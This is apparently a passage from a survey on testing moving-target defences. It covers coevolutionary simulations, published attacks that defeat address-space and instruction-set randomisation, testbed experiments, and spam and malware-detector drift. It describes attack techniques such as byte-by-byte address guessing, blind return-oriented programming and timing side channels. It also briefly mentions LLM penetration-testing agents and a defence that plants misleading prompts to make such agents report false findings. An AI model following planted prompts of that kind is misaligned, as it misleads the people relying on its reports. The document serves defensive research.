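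Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge compared a version that adjusts *v* automatically with their own method, which replaces some of the leading side's best members with that side's worst. Their method prevented disengagement in every run for 38 of 50 combinations of mutation settings, while the automatic version did so for 12. The two methods reached the best possible solution about equally often, so preventing disengagement more often did not by itself produce better solutions.

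### Testing every generation against every other

To find out whether a population has really improved, a researcher can save members of each generation and play every generation's attackers against every generation's defenders. For the four-service example, the table below gives the attacks' total score out of a possible 18:

| | Original defences | Defences after generation 1 | Defences after generation 2 |
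|---|---|---|---|
| **Original attacks** | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| **Attacks after generation 1** | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| **Attacks after generation 2** | 10 | 10 | 8 |

Neither the defences nor the attacks improved steadily, since the numbers do not fall from left to right in every row or rise from top to bottom in every column. The final defences hold the final attacks to 8 points but concede 10 to the original attacks, which scored only 8 against the original defences. By dropping AC, the defenders lost their best protection against an old attack.

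Simione and Nolfi ran a 150,000-generation experiment five times, making such a comparison every 10,000 generations. The plain algorithm showed no lasting progress. With their method, the final predators scored about 0.25 against prey of their own generation but about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. Later robots also did better than earlier ones against opponents from generations after both, which neither had met in training.

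O'Reilly and Hemberg use a related procedure to choose network defences. They collect the best attacks and defences from several runs, play all of them against each other, and add attacks that the defences have not been tested against. Knezevic and colleagues reported only averages from contests within each scenario, so their results don't show whether MOVE's later defences could still stop its earlier attacks. Opponents that never change can provide another check. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) gives the example of testing evolved poker players against fixed reference strategies.

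### Simulated and real adaptation

A simulated attack that defeats a defence proves that the attack is possible under the simulator's rules. If no such attack evolves, that is weaker evidence that the defence works, because the search may have missed one or the simulator may lack the necessary actions. O'Reilly and colleagues, for example, use a formal grammar to define every attack their program can produce. A grammar for disabling servers cannot produce an attack that steals an administrator's password.

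Simulated attackers can also be worse than people at simple decisions. In the game with two operating systems, Winterrose and Carter's attackers often kept working on an exploit for about 182 matches, although an exploit usually took about 100 to finish. They had learned when the defender would switch, but had not learned to stop once the exploit was finished.

In other ways the simulated attackers had an unrealistic advantage. Thirty attackers evolving for 100 generations play 3,000 games against the same unchanging defender, with no penalty for failure. A generation therefore has no fixed equivalent in calendar time. Game length is easier to interpret because it can be compared with the time an exploit takes to develop. In Winterrose and colleagues' simulation, the rotation was better in games three times as long as the development time, and the random schedule was better in games five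 times as long. If a real exploit took a month and the defender switched about once a day, the random schedule would become the better one somewhere between three and five months, provided the rest of the model held.

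## Published attacks on address-space and instruction-set randomisation

A successful attack disproves any claim that a defence is secure under the conditions of the attack, but a failed attack proves little. *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (Shacham, Page and colleagues, 2004) gives an example from the Apache web server. For several days, Apache's developers believed that on 32-bit Unix systems a newly discovered bug could do no more than crash the server's child processes. They corrected themselves after someone released a working exploit.

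Most of the attacks below start from a bug that lets the attacker corrupt memory, since randomisation is meant to make such bugs hard to exploit. Researchers sometimes plant the bug or turn off other defences. Their results then show what an attacker can do with the bug, but not how often attackers find one.

### Ways to defeat a random secret

Evans and colleagues classify attacks on randomisation by how the attacker deals with the secret. A circumvention attack does not need the secret. Return-oriented programming circumvents instruction-set randomisation by chaining short fragments of the program's own code, known as gadgets, so the attacker injects no instructions. Incomplete randomisation also allows circumvention. Mac OS X Snow Leopard, for example, randomised the position of libraries but not of the stack, heap or program code.

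In a deputy attack, the program applies the secret for the attacker. A partial overwrite is similar, but exploits an address already stored in memory. ASLR leaves the distances inside a region unchanged, so an attacker who changes only the last part of a stored address can redirect the program to a nearby function without knowing where the region is.

An entropy-reduction attack needs fewer guesses than a brute-force attack because it makes many of the possible secrets work. Browsers are vulnerable to entropy reduction because a malicious web page can run a script that fills much of the heap with copies of the attack code. A jump to a guessed address is then likely to reach one of the copies, often on the first attempt.

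In a probing attack, the attacker learns about the secret before using it. Some probes only confirm or rule out a guess, while others return part of the program's memory. For instance, some C functions don't mark the end of text that fills its buffer, so a program that prints the text will also print whatever comes next in memory, which may include addresses. Evans and colleagues call the attack incremental if the attacker needs several successful probes to collect enough of the secret.

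### Guessing addresses on 32-bit systems

Shacham and colleagues attacked an Apache server protected by PaX, which randomised the server's address space and prevented it from running injected code. The current version of Apache had no known bug suitable for the attack, so they added one modelled on a flaw in an Oracle module for Apache.

Earlier exploits of this type required addresses in both the stack and the C library, so an attacker had to guess 40 bits at once. Shacham and colleagues used an address that the program itself had left on the stack. They then had to guess only the library's position, which had 16 bits of entropy. Each wrong guess crashed a child process, and Apache replaced it with another that had the same layout.

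In 10 trials, the attack took between 29 and 810 seconds, with an average of 216. Finding the library takes about 32,768 guesses on average, so the attack made roughly 150 guesses per second. By default, Apache handled up to 150 connections at once, and critics objected that the attack's speed depended on this and that other servers might handle fewer. Handling fewer connections would slow the attack without adding any entropy.

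The defence failed because the addresses were too predictable, and Shacham and colleagues doubted that a 32-bit system could make them unpredictable enough. Without major changes to memory management, such a system could randomise at most 20 bits when a program starts. With 20 bits, the attack would take 16 times as long, or just under an hour. Shuffling the functions inside the library would hinder attackers who needed several functions, but this attack needed only one. Re-randomising the layout after every guess would at most double the attacker's work.

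PaX's developers had suggested adding a "watcher" to detect crashes and respond. Shacham and colleagues argued that an administrator could not diagnose the problem within 216 seconds, and that shutting the server down automatically would let anyone take a website offline. Blocking the source of the requests would not stop an attacker who controlled thousands of machines. If the watcher reacted only after ten crashes in a minute, the attacker could make nine guesses a minute.

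At nine guesses a minute, the average attack would take two and a half days. Grsecurity, a set of Linux security patches that included PaX, reportedly made a program wait 30 seconds after a crash before it could create another process. If this limited the attacker to one guess every 30 seconds, the average attack would take about 11 days. Such delays give an administrator days rather than minutes to respond, although they don't fix the low entropy.

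Shacham and colleagues considered 64-bit systems the most promising solution and expected them to have at least 40 bits available for randomisation. At 150 guesses a second, finding a 40-bit secret would take more than a century on average. Linux later used only 28 bits for libraries, which would take about ten days to guess at the same rate. An administrator would still have a good chance of noticing the around 134 million requests needed. Attackers on 64-bit systems therefore had more reason to look for ways to learn addresses than to guess them.

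### Guessing instruction-set keys one byte at a time

The keys for instruction-set randomisation were too long to guess whole, but *Where's the FEEB?* (Sovarel, Evans and Paul, 2005) showed that an attacker could sometimes guess them in pieces. The attack tested one or two bytes at a time, using short instructions whose effects were visible over the network. A wrong guess usually crashed the process and closed the connection, while a correct one kept the connection open or produced a normal reply. Each confirmed byte made the next one easier to test.

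In the design by Kc and colleagues, a four-byte key repeats throughout the program, so an attacker who confirms four bytes has the whole key. RISE uses a key that can be as long as the program, but the attacker needs only about 100 bytes of it. Sovarel and colleagues wrote a 98-byte program that could run a much larger worm in small blocks, using only the memory for which the attacker knew the key. Finding the key bytes took just over six minutes on average when the attack began with a two-byte instruction, and less than two minutes when it began with a one-byte instruction.

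Sovarel and colleagues obtained these times under favourable conditions. They attacked a small server that they had written with a suitable bug, and they turned off its address randomisation. They also had to alter RISE. In the original, each child process drew its own key for memory that the server had not yet used, so what an attacker learned from one process was useless against the next. They acknowledged that RISE was not vulnerable without their change. The experiment therefore shows that a long key is not enough and that redrawing the key protected RISE.

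Hobson and colleagues treat this attack as a failure of unpredictability and give the entropy as 7 bits, or an average of 128 guesses per byte. But a random 32-bit key has 32 bits of entropy before the first guess. The attack is fast because each confirmed byte stays valid while the attacker tests the others, which is a failure of timeliness.

Sovarel and colleagues suggested several remedies. A strong cipher such as AES would protect the key better than XOR, but decoding every instruction with it might be too slow. Choosing a new key after every crash would stop the attack, although an attacker could then keep the server constantly restarting. On processors whose instructions all have the same length, typically at least 32 bits, the attacker would have to guess that many bits at once.

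### Reading code that has been finely shuffled

According to its documentation, PaX offered protection only if the attacker could not use the bug to reveal the memory layout. Because one leaked address can reveal the location of all the code in a library, researchers developed fine-grained randomisation, which also shuffles functions, smaller blocks of code or individual instructions.

In *Just-In-Time Code Reuse* (2013), Snow, Monrose and colleagues showed how an attacker could overcome code randomisation by reading the shuffled code during the attack. They assumed that the attacker knew one code address and had a bug that could reveal memory repeatedly. A script running inside the program, such as JavaScript in a browser, would use the bug to follow references from one part of the code to another, collect gadgets and assemble them into an attack.

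Their attack on Internet Explorer 8 took 22.5 seconds. They also attacked Internet Explorer 10 through two bugs in a plugin they had written. The attack took 15.4 seconds with the bug that revealed memory slowly and 2.3 seconds with the one that revealed it directly. In offline tests on Internet Explorer, 78 per cent of the possible starting points led to enough gadgets for an attack.

Snow and colleagues tested the effect of fine-grained randomisation with a tool that reorders and replaces instructions. The applications they tried it on would no longer run, so they compared memory snapshots of 52 libraries with and without the changes. They found slightly more gadgets in the randomised versions, because the changes created some new gadgets while removing others.

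This was another failure of timeliness, because the code stayed in place while the attacker read it. Snow and colleagues agreed that frequent re-randomisation would stop the attack, but expected its overhead to be too high. They cited an operating-system design with an overhead of nearly 50 per cent when it re-randomised every second and more than 10 per cent when it re-randomised every five seconds.

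In *Methodologies for Quantifying (Re-)randomization Security and Timing under JIT-ROP*, Ahmed, Xiao and colleagues (2020), including Snow and Monrose, later estimated how often a program would have to re-randomise its memory layout. The longest safe interval was between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds, depending on the application. Five seconds would be too long, and one second might add too much overhead, although the overhead figures come from a different kind of software.

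Ahmed and colleagues also found that a single instruction-level randomisation defeated the gadget-finding techniques then in use. This qualifies the earlier pessimism about fine-grained randomisation. The software company GrammaTech, whose partners at the University of Virginia had developed a method of this type, had already called some of Snow and colleagues' claims about it "debatable". However, an attacker may find a technique that such randomisation does not defeat.

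### Attacking a server without a copy of its program

Snow and colleagues described an attacker who could run a script inside the target program. In 2014, *Hacking Blind*, by Bittau, Belay and colleagues, described attacks on servers from outside, made without a copy of the program. The attacker needed to know only how to trigger a stack buffer overflow and whether each request crashed the server.

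The attacker first guesses the bytes of an address stored on the stack, one at a time. A wrong byte usually crashes the process, while a correct one lets it continue. Bittau and colleagues compared the average number of requests with the number needed to guess the whole address:

| System | Entropy | Guessing the whole address | Guessing byte by byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Linux | 16 bits | 32,768 | 512 |
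| 64-bit Linux | 28 bits | about 134 million | 640 |
| 64-bit Mac OS X | 16 bits | 32,768 | 640 |

Moving from 32-bit to 64-bit Linux makes guessing the whole address about 4,000 times harder, but guessing it byte by byte only 25 per cent harder. The attacker then uses further crashes to find enough gadgets to make the server send back its own program. Bittau and colleagues' automated tool took control of a server in fewer than 4,000 requests, or about 20 minutes. It worked against the web server nginx, the database MySQL with a vulnerable library, and a small private server written by a colleague. Keeping the private server's program secret did not protect it, which is consistent with what Kerckhoffs's principle would suggest.

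The attack works on a fully randomised server only if the server restarts with the same layout after each crash. Many servers do, because they create new processes by copying an existing one. Bittau and colleagues recommended randomising the whole program and drawing a new layout after every crash, so that each crash would invalidate the bytes the attacker had already confirmed. Some services already do this, and others lack the gadgets the attack requires.

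Researchers found that some programs on a user's own computer can survive certain memory errors, which lets an attacker continue probing. These programs had seemed safe from repeated guessing because a crash normally closes them. A defence that re-randomises only after a crash would not respond to such probes.

### Moving after each output and hiding the code

A defence can also time its movement by what the attacker might have seen. For a server, it would move after the server sends output and before it processes more input. Hobson and the same four colleagues built TASR, which does this for a program's code. It protects against leaks that pass through the network, even if nothing crashes. But a malicious script inside a browser can read an address and use it without any output in between.

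Another approach is to stop attackers from reading the code. Sadeghi (2017), in *Moving Targets vs. Moving Adversaries*, describes Readactor and ASLR Guard as responses to just-in-time code reuse. Readactor lets the processor run code that the program cannot read. A program's readable data also contains function addresses, which can leak the code's location indirectly, so Readactor replaces them with the addresses of small intermediate routines that do not reveal where the real code is. An attacker may still work out what an intermediate routine does and call it without knowing where the real code is. In that case coverage has failed, because the attacker can still use part of the program despite the randomisation.

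A defence that relied on no secret would avoid leaks altogether. Evans and colleagues describe a system that, like Reverse Stack, runs two copies of a program and compares them, but no memory address is valid in both. An attack that depends on a particular address can therefore work in at most one copy. This defeats guessing and probing for addresses, but attacks that don't need an exact address can still work. The two copies must also behave identically on legitimate input, which is difficult to ensure for programs that run several tasks at once.

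### Side channels

In 2017, researchers at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam demonstrated AnC, a side-channel attack, which gets information from a physical effect of a computation, such as how long it takes. AnC lets a script on a web page recover memory addresses without a bug that reveals memory. To find data in memory, a processor looks up the data's address in a series of tables, and the address determines which entries the processor reads. The script times its own memory accesses to work out which entries were read, and from those it recovers the address. Browser makers had reduced the precision of the clocks available to scripts, but the researchers found other ways to measure time.

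Operating systems face the same problem when they hide the position of the kernel. Since 2018, Linux has been able to remove most of the kernel from the address tables that ordinary programs use, but a small part has to remain so that programs can call the kernel. In 2022, researchers at MIT published EntryBleed, a timing attack that locates this part on Intel processors. The part is at a fixed distance from the rest of the kernel, so finding it reveals where the kernel is. In both attacks, coverage failed because something outside the randomised layout revealed the layout.

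### ASLR beside newer defences

Software companies still use ASLR, but as one layer among several. Microsoft classes it as "defence in depth", and a bypass alone does not normally qualify for a security update, because the attacker also needs another vulnerability. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of the bugs that these attacks exploit. Google reported in November 2025 that memory-safety bugs had fallen below 20 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities, after years of writing more new code in such languages. Older C and C++ code is still in use and needs other protection.

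Memory tagging can protect this older code. The system gives each piece of memory a 4-bit tag and puts the same tag in pointers to it, and the processor blocks an access if the tags don't match. Apple announced in September 2025 that the iPhone 17 would have memory tagging always on for the kernel and many other system processes. An attacker who guesses a tag at random succeeds about one time in 16, but a wrong guess normally stops the program.

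Tags can also leak through side channels. In 2024, the TikTag attack read tags on a Google Pixel 8 this way, with a success rate above 95 per cent in under four seconds. Apple said it had designed its version of memory tagging to keep tags secret from such attacks.

ASLR also still leaves some memory unrandomised. In November 2025, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, described a case in Linux on 64-bit Arm processors. The kernel's data has a randomised address, but it also appears in a second map of memory that Linux does not randomise. Pixel phones load the kernel at the same physical address every time they start, so its data is always at the same place in the second map. An attacker with a bug that allows writing to kernel memory can therefore change this data without finding the kernel's randomised address.

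## Experiments with moving networks, platforms and power grids

A published attack shows that a defence can fail, but not how often. To estimate that, researchers build a small network, called a testbed, run the defence on it and attack it repeatedly. The results can include delays that mathematical models often leave out, such as the time it takes to scan a network or restart a server.

### Changing paths every few seconds

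*MTD-Playground* (Farhad, Tahera and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that changes the paths traffic takes. The virtual network had four switches and five hosts: an attacker, a public web server, an application server, a database server and an ordinary user's machine. A central controller chose paths at random every 10, 20 or 30 seconds.

The attacker wanted to copy data from the database and had three ways to reach it. In the first, the attacker ran code on the web server, moved on to the application server and stole credentials. In the second, known as server-side request forgery, the attacker tricked the web server into contacting the application server on the attacker's behalf. In the third, the attacker started with valid credentials. The table gives the attack success rate and the time needed to complete each attack:

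| Path changes | Running code | Request forgery | Valid credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100%, 63 s | 100%, 43 s | 100%, 63 s |
| Every 30 s | 54%, 90 s | 73%, 63 s | 64%, 84 s |
| Every 20 s | 36%, 109 s | 60%, 75 s | 49%, 95 s |
| Every 10 s | 4%, 311 s | 20%, 210 s | 16%, 160 s |

Farhad and colleagues ran the attacks on the testbed, but they calculated these figures from formulas instead of counting successes. They assumed that the attacker needs three seconds to scan and five to prepare and run an exploit, and that a change of path during those eight seconds makes the scan useless. If the paths change every *T* seconds, an attempt that starts at a random moment avoids a change with probability

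*R* = (*T* − 8)/*T*.

With changes every ten seconds, *R* is 20 per cent. Request forgery needs one step, so its success rate is 20 per cent. The code-running attack needs two steps, so its success rate is 0.2², or 4 per cent. An attacker with valid credentials needs only six seconds per step, which raises the two-step rate to 0.4², or 16 per cent.

The results depend heavily on the attacker's assumed speed. If scanning and exploitation took five seconds instead of eight, the success rates with ten-second changes would be between 25 and 50 per cent. If they took 11 seconds, the rates would be zero or 1 per cent.

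The success rates are for an attacker who gives up if the path changes at the wrong moment, while the completion times are for one who keeps scanning until the attack works. The persistent attacker always gets the data, and changing the path every ten seconds delays the attack by only about one and a half to four minutes.

Some of the inputs are doubtful too. The formula gives the 63-second baseline only with the moving network's scanning times, and gives about 50 seconds with the times listed for the static network. In all three attacks, copying the data took 1.81 times as long with changes every ten seconds as with changes every 30 seconds. Separate measurements would rarely agree so closely, so Farhad and colleagues may have scaled some figures from others. The only number of runs they report is ten.

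Farhad and colleagues' attacker knows that the network moves but not its layout or schedule, and follows a fixed series of steps without learning either. They acknowledge that real attackers may adapt more. The network changes at fixed ten-second intervals, so an attacker who worked out the timing could fit each eight-second step between changes and succeed every time.

It is also unclear why changing the path would make a scan useless. The hosts kept their addresses, and users never lost service during the ten runs. An exploit sent to the web server's address should still arrive by whichever path the controller has chosen.

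Changing paths every ten seconds raised the delay between the attacker and the web server from 5.2 to 9.1 milliseconds, and between the web and application servers from 1.9 to 4.7. The delay between the application server and the database fell, and all three connections carried more data per second. Farhad and colleagues attribute the improvements to more direct forwarding rules, so a static network with the same rules might improve as much. They report an overall overhead of 4.9 per cent regardless of how often the paths change, but that figure matches only their measurements for 30-second changes. The same calculation gives about 23 per cent for ten-second changes.

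### Brief and lasting control of a platform

Carter and colleagues tested real exploits against an application that they moved among up to five operating systems using Talent. The application stayed on each system for 20 to 30 seconds. One exploit disabled Gentoo, another overloaded Fedora and CentOS, and neither worked on Debian or FreeBSD. One or both exploits became available at random times during a 15-minute run and reached every platform in use simultaneously. The researchers collected 300 samples for each configuration.

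They measured how much of the time the attacker had control for longer than a required period. Using fewer platforms was safer if the attacker needed control only briefly, but using more was safer if the required period was much longer than the time between moves.

A simple calculation shows why. With both exploits available, three of the five platforms are vulnerable. A defender who picks one at random and stays on it has a 60 per cent chance of picking a vulnerable one. If the defender instead picks two and moves between them, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is 90 per cent, which is enough for an attacker who needs only a moment. The chance that both are vulnerable is only 30 per cent, so an attacker who needs uninterrupted control does worse than against a single platform. With three platforms, at least one is always vulnerable, but the chance that all three are is only 10 per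 cent.

Using more platforms can also help an attacker who needs control for more than half the total time, but not continuously. If the application divides its time equally among all five platforms, it spends 60 per cent of it on vulnerable ones and the attacker always wins. If the defender instead uses only two platforms, picked at random, the attacker wins only when both are vulnerable, which has a 30 per cent chance of happening.

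In a separate simulation, Carter and colleagues compared ways to choose the next platform. The attacker had to find three vulnerable platforms in a row, and similar operating systems were more likely to share a vulnerability. Over 100 moves, the attacker succeeded in 79 per cent of trials when the defender chose among all five platforms at random, and in 2 per cent when the defender rotated through three dissimilar ones. Rotating through three randomly picked platforms worked less well than rotating through dissimilar ones, so the benefit did not come only from using fewer platforms.

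The application was on a vulnerable platform 54 per cent of the time with random choice and 49 per cent with the dissimilar rotation, so a tester who used only this measure would have seen little difference between the two.

The attacker in both experiments already had the exploits and used them on every platform at once, so a predictable rotation gave the attacker no advantage. Carter and colleagues left attackers who change tactics to future work. In simulations by Winterrose and colleagues, a similar rotation lost its advantage in long games when attackers could develop new exploits.

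### Two defences on one server

Connell, Pham and Philip (2018), in *Analysis of Concurrent Moving Target Defenses*, changed a server's address and web software together at unpredictable times. Each change selected Apache, Nginx or Lighttpd at random, and only Apache had the flaw used in the attack. An automated attacker took 28 seconds to scan for the right operating system, identify the web software and launch the exploit.

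Each cell below gives the success rate over 500 attacks, then the share of the time that the server was available to a simulated user:

| Web software | Fixed address | New address every 120 s on average | New address every 30 s on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Apache | 100%, 100% | 78%, 92% | 40%, 74% |
| Changes every 120 s on average | 21%, 99.7% | 10%, 91% | 5%, 69% |
| Changes every 20 s on average | 12%, 97% | 3%, 91% | 2%, 68% |

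Changing the software gave more protection than changing addresses and took less time, at 0.6 seconds per change compared with 9.6. Much of this protection came from having different programs rather than from switching between them, since choosing one of the three at random and never changing it would already reduce the attacker's success rate to 33 per cent.

Connell and colleagues predicted the success rate with both defences running as

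(*A*/3) × e^(−28(1/*s* + 1/*i*)),

where *A* is the server's availability, and *s* and *i* are the average numbers of seconds between software and address changes. The exponential term is the chance that neither changes during the attack. For the fastest setting the formula predicts 2.4 per cent, close to the observed 2.2. It was less reliable for availability. When the software changed every 30 seconds and the address every 120, the server was available 69 per cent of the time instead of the predicted 91.

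They scored each setting on security and availability. With three-quarters of the weight on availability and a target of 99 per cent, the best setting was to change the software every 30 seconds and keep the address fixed.

The attacker in this experiment made only one attempt. If repeated attempts were independent, an attacker facing the fastest setting would have an even chance of succeeding within about 31 attempts, or roughly a quarter of an hour. More servers also gave the attacker more chances. With six servers at this setting, the attacker compromised at least one server in 22 of 100 trials.

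Movement can also improve service during an attack. *The INSuRE Project* (2017) describes a student project in which a system switched between Apache and Nginx every 15 to 60 seconds. Under simulated attack, a WordPress site ran normally 76 per cent of the time with switching and 13 per cent without it.

### Attackers and defenders who learn

In *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion*, Xiao and Weng (2026) allowed the attacker to learn. They simulated everything, including the power grid, the defence and the attacker. They used two standard test grids with 118 and 300 buses, the points where power lines and equipment connect.

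Grid operators check meter readings against a mathematical model of the grid. An attacker who knows the model can falsify several readings so that they still fit it. A moving-target defence adjusts some lines' reactance, an electrical property that affects how power divides among lines. False readings calculated from the old values may then fail the check.

Earlier methods usually calculate one adjustment for each set of conditions. Xiao and Weng trained diffusion models, a type of generative AI, to propose several. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, their method detected 98.5 per cent of attacks on the 118-bus grid, while an earlier method that weighs security against cost detected 95.7 per cent. But the attacker still used the grid model from before the adjustment, so the test doesn't show how well the method detects an attacker who learns the new one.

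In another simulation, the attacker trained a neural network on past readings from the adjusted grid and used it to construct false readings. Xiao and Weng generated 100 attacks for each amount of past data. The more data the attacker had, the fewer attacks the operator detected, whichever method the defender used. Detection fell fastest with the earlier method, which tended to choose similar adjustments under similar conditions. It held up best when the defender chose at random among up to five adjustments proposed by the new method.

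Variety in the adjustments therefore slowed this attacker's learning but did not stop it. A more capable attacker might notice when an adjustment recurs and learn each one separately, which Xiao and Weng leave to future work. The simulation also leaves out practical problems such as wear on the equipment that adjusts the lines.

A defender can also learn from an attacker's past scans. *LLM* (2026), whose title refers to a "look-ahead" defence rather than a language model, uses them to decide which addresses to give machines next. On a network with eight hosts and 256 addresses, attackers found fewer of the machines' addresses than they did with two earlier defences. Against purely random scanning, however, the new defence did no better than one of the earlier ones, so an attacker who knows that it looks for patterns can remove much of its advantage by scanning at random.

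Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories wanted to know how quickly machine learning could break their moving-target defence, according to Help Net Security's *Moving target defense must keep cyber attackers guessing*. A defender who knows how long an attacker needs to learn a randomisation pattern can change the pattern before the attacker learns it.

### People and language models as attackers

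Human attackers can abandon a plan that isn't working, which the scripts in these testbeds could not do, and what they know may also change how they behave. When red-teamers attacked a network with decoys in one experiment, the decoys had the greatest effect when the red-teamers knew that deception was in use. Telling attackers about a defence, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires, does not always weaken it. Moving addresses may not have the same psychological effect as decoys, though. To find out whether people get better at attacking a moving target, researchers would need the same participants to attack it several times, with new random values each time.

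Language-model agents can also choose their next step based on what they find. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) tested agents that started with access to a company-style network and tried to reach other machines on it. The agents moved through the network at a cost competitive with professional testers'.

Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *ZERO-APT*, observed that researchers typically test such agents on static targets that do not detect or respond to attacks. They added a second language model that reads the system's activity logs and tries to detect the attack as it happens, but the target itself still does not move.

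Defenders can also plant misleading prompts and files for these agents to read. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes one such defence, Cloak Honey Trap, which leads agents to follow false leads, waste tokens and report incorrect findings.

Human attackers find it tedious to repeat reconnaissance after every move, but an automated agent may be able to do so with little effort. A moving defence that discourages human attackers may therefore only delay an automated one.

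### What the trials repeat

The main experiments differ in what the attacker knows, what the researchers repeated and what the defence cost:

| Experiment | Attacker's knowledge | Repetition | Cost of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farhad and colleagues | Paths change, but not when | 10 runs; success rates calculated | Longer delays on two of three connections |
| Carter and colleagues | Exploits for up to three platforms | 300 samples per configuration | Not measured |
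| Connell and colleagues | Which system and software to look for | 500 attacks per setting | Server unavailable up to 35% of the time |
| Xiao and Weng | Old grid model, or past readings | 100 simulated attacks per amount of data | About $1,700 an hour in extra generation costs |

More trials give a more precise success rate only for the attack being repeated. Connell and colleagues launched the same scripted attack 500 times per setting, and only the timing and the defender's random choices varied. They therefore tested a single fixed attack, as Forrest and colleagues did in their trial with lpr. Only Xiao and Weng varied how much the attacker had learned.

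Small testbeds also leave out much of what makes a large network hard to defend. A network of five hosts has few of the old programs, unusual connections and administrative mistakes that might cause a moving defence to fail or give an attacker another way in. Researchers choose the testbed's vulnerabilities too, so a 4 per cent success rate there does not mean that 4 per cent of real attacks would succeed.

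The experiments are also short, while a real attacker may have months to prepare and could find exploits for Nginx and Lighttpd as well as Apache. If those exploits took equally long to run, Connell and colleagues' formula would no longer divide by three. With a fixed address, the predicted success rate would rise from 8 to 24 per cent if the software changed every 20 seconds, and from 26 to 79 per cent if it changed every 120 seconds.

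## Records of real attackers and of deployed defences

Real attackers can change anything about an attack, including its target, and they have years to do it. Researchers can study them only through records such as archives of spam and malware, reports on break-ins, and lists of exploited vulnerabilities.

### How spam changed as filters changed

SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, applies hundreds of rules to each message. Each rule looks for one trick, such as a misspelling of "Viagra", and adds to the message's score if it finds it. The filter blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold, usually 5. Researchers can run the filter on an archive of old spam to see how common each trick was at different times.

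Pu and Webb did this in 2006 with 495 of the filter's tests. They found that 48 per cent of the tricks died out, 13 per cent persisted even though filters detected them, and 39 per cent had a more complicated history. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated the analysis on 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007 and classed 51 per cent of tricks as extinct and 31 per cent as persistent. The two extinction figures are hard to compare because Pu and Webb did not publish their sorting rule, so Irwin and Friedman devised their own, which also counts a trick as extinct if it hardly ever appeared.

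In 2010, Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, looked at whether the filters had caused these changes. They ran six SpamAssassin releases, dating from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. The rules introduced in each release matched less spam after the release came out. The only exception was the newest release, which was less than a year old. Most tricks declined once the filter had a rule for them, but some spread:

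| Trick | Year of rule | Share of spam before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged Outlook message ID | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer gives a name made of four numbers | 2007 | 2% | 9% |

Five of the ten persistent tricks that Calais Guerra and colleagues list involve the greeting that a sending computer uses to introduce itself. Spammers were by then sending much of their mail through hijacked computers, so these greetings may have been harder to change than the wording of a message.

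The declines do not prove that spammers were reacting to SpamAssassin. Developers write rules for tricks that are already common, and a trick at its peak is likely to become less common anyway. For example, spammers began to use HTML code to disguise words less often at the end of 2003. Pu and Webb credited filters with this decline, and Calais Guerra and colleagues thought SpamAssassin's history supported that explanation. But SpamAssassin had no rule for the trick until June 2004, so if filters started the decline, they were other filters.

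It is also hard to say how fast spam changed. The January 2007 release matched more rules than any other release for over 65 per cent of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30 per cent of the spam from 2007. Part of that drop occurred because the developers of the 2009 release had seen the 2007 spam when they wrote their rules. In an earlier analysis of only 2,500 messages, Sullivan attributed 70 per cent of the variation in spam to features that were stable over time and 16 per cent to features that changed, and concluded that spam evolves slowly.

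Spammers also did not all change together. In 2010 the newest SpamAssassin release best matched about 60 per cent of spam, and older releases best matched the rest. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers were still using old software. Discarding old rules is therefore risky, and SpamAssassin's developers removed 253 rules and added 92 for the 2009 release. Spam that best matched the 2007 release became more common again in 2010, possibly because spammers noticed that the new release was worse at catching it.

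### Malware detectors that go out of date

Researchers train malware detectors on examples of malicious and harmless software. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argued that many tests of Android malware detectors were unrealistic because they ignored the order in which apps appeared. A detector could train on apps that were newer than the ones in the test. Some published F1 scores were as high as 0.99. This score is

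F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the share of flagged apps that are malicious and *R* is the share of malicious apps that the detector flags.

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, trained detectors on Android apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on apps up to 2025, using a collection of about a million. These are the average results for LightGBM, a standard machine-learning method:

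| Year of test apps | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–17 | 0.59 | 51% | 1.9% |
| 2018–25 | 0.47 | 64% | 1.3% |

Results varied widely from year to year. Malware was scarce in some years of the collection, which lowers F1 even if the detector works just as well. For example, the Android collection described in *Better Call Graphs* (2025) has 3,897 harmless apps from 2021 and only 52 malicious ones. But the share of malware missed does not depend on this balance, so the detector did get much worse.

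How quickly a detector ages depends on the data. When Haque and colleagues used an older collection, LightGBM missed 22 per cent of malware in the first year after its training data, 48 per cent in the second and 45 per cent over the next four years. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) reports very different results from two datasets that cover the same years, and warns that a good result can come from a lucky choice of the date at which the data are split.

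*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tested LightGBM again, on 858,859 apps, and found that detection based on an app's behaviour did not hold up better over time than detection based on its files. With features taken from the files, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.40 on somewhat later apps and 0.36 on much later ones. With features recorded while the app ran, it fell from 0.85 to 0.35 and then 0.25. Malware has to do something harmful when it runs, just as a polymorphic virus had to decrypt itself, but the recorded behaviour also included details that are easy to change, such as file paths and internet domains. Combining several kinds of features raised F1 on the latest apps to 0.48.

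Little of this decay can be a response to the detectors in the tests. Haque and colleagues trained their detectors years after most of the malware appeared, so the malware's writers could not have been trying to evade them. The writers may have been evading commercial antivirus products or writing for newer versions of Android. *TIF* (2025) calls this gradual change "natural drift" and distinguishes it from attacks by someone who knows how the detector works. A detector in wide use could decay faster because attackers can study it, though its owner would also retrain it. Retraining may not be enough to keep performance steady, according to the extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024).

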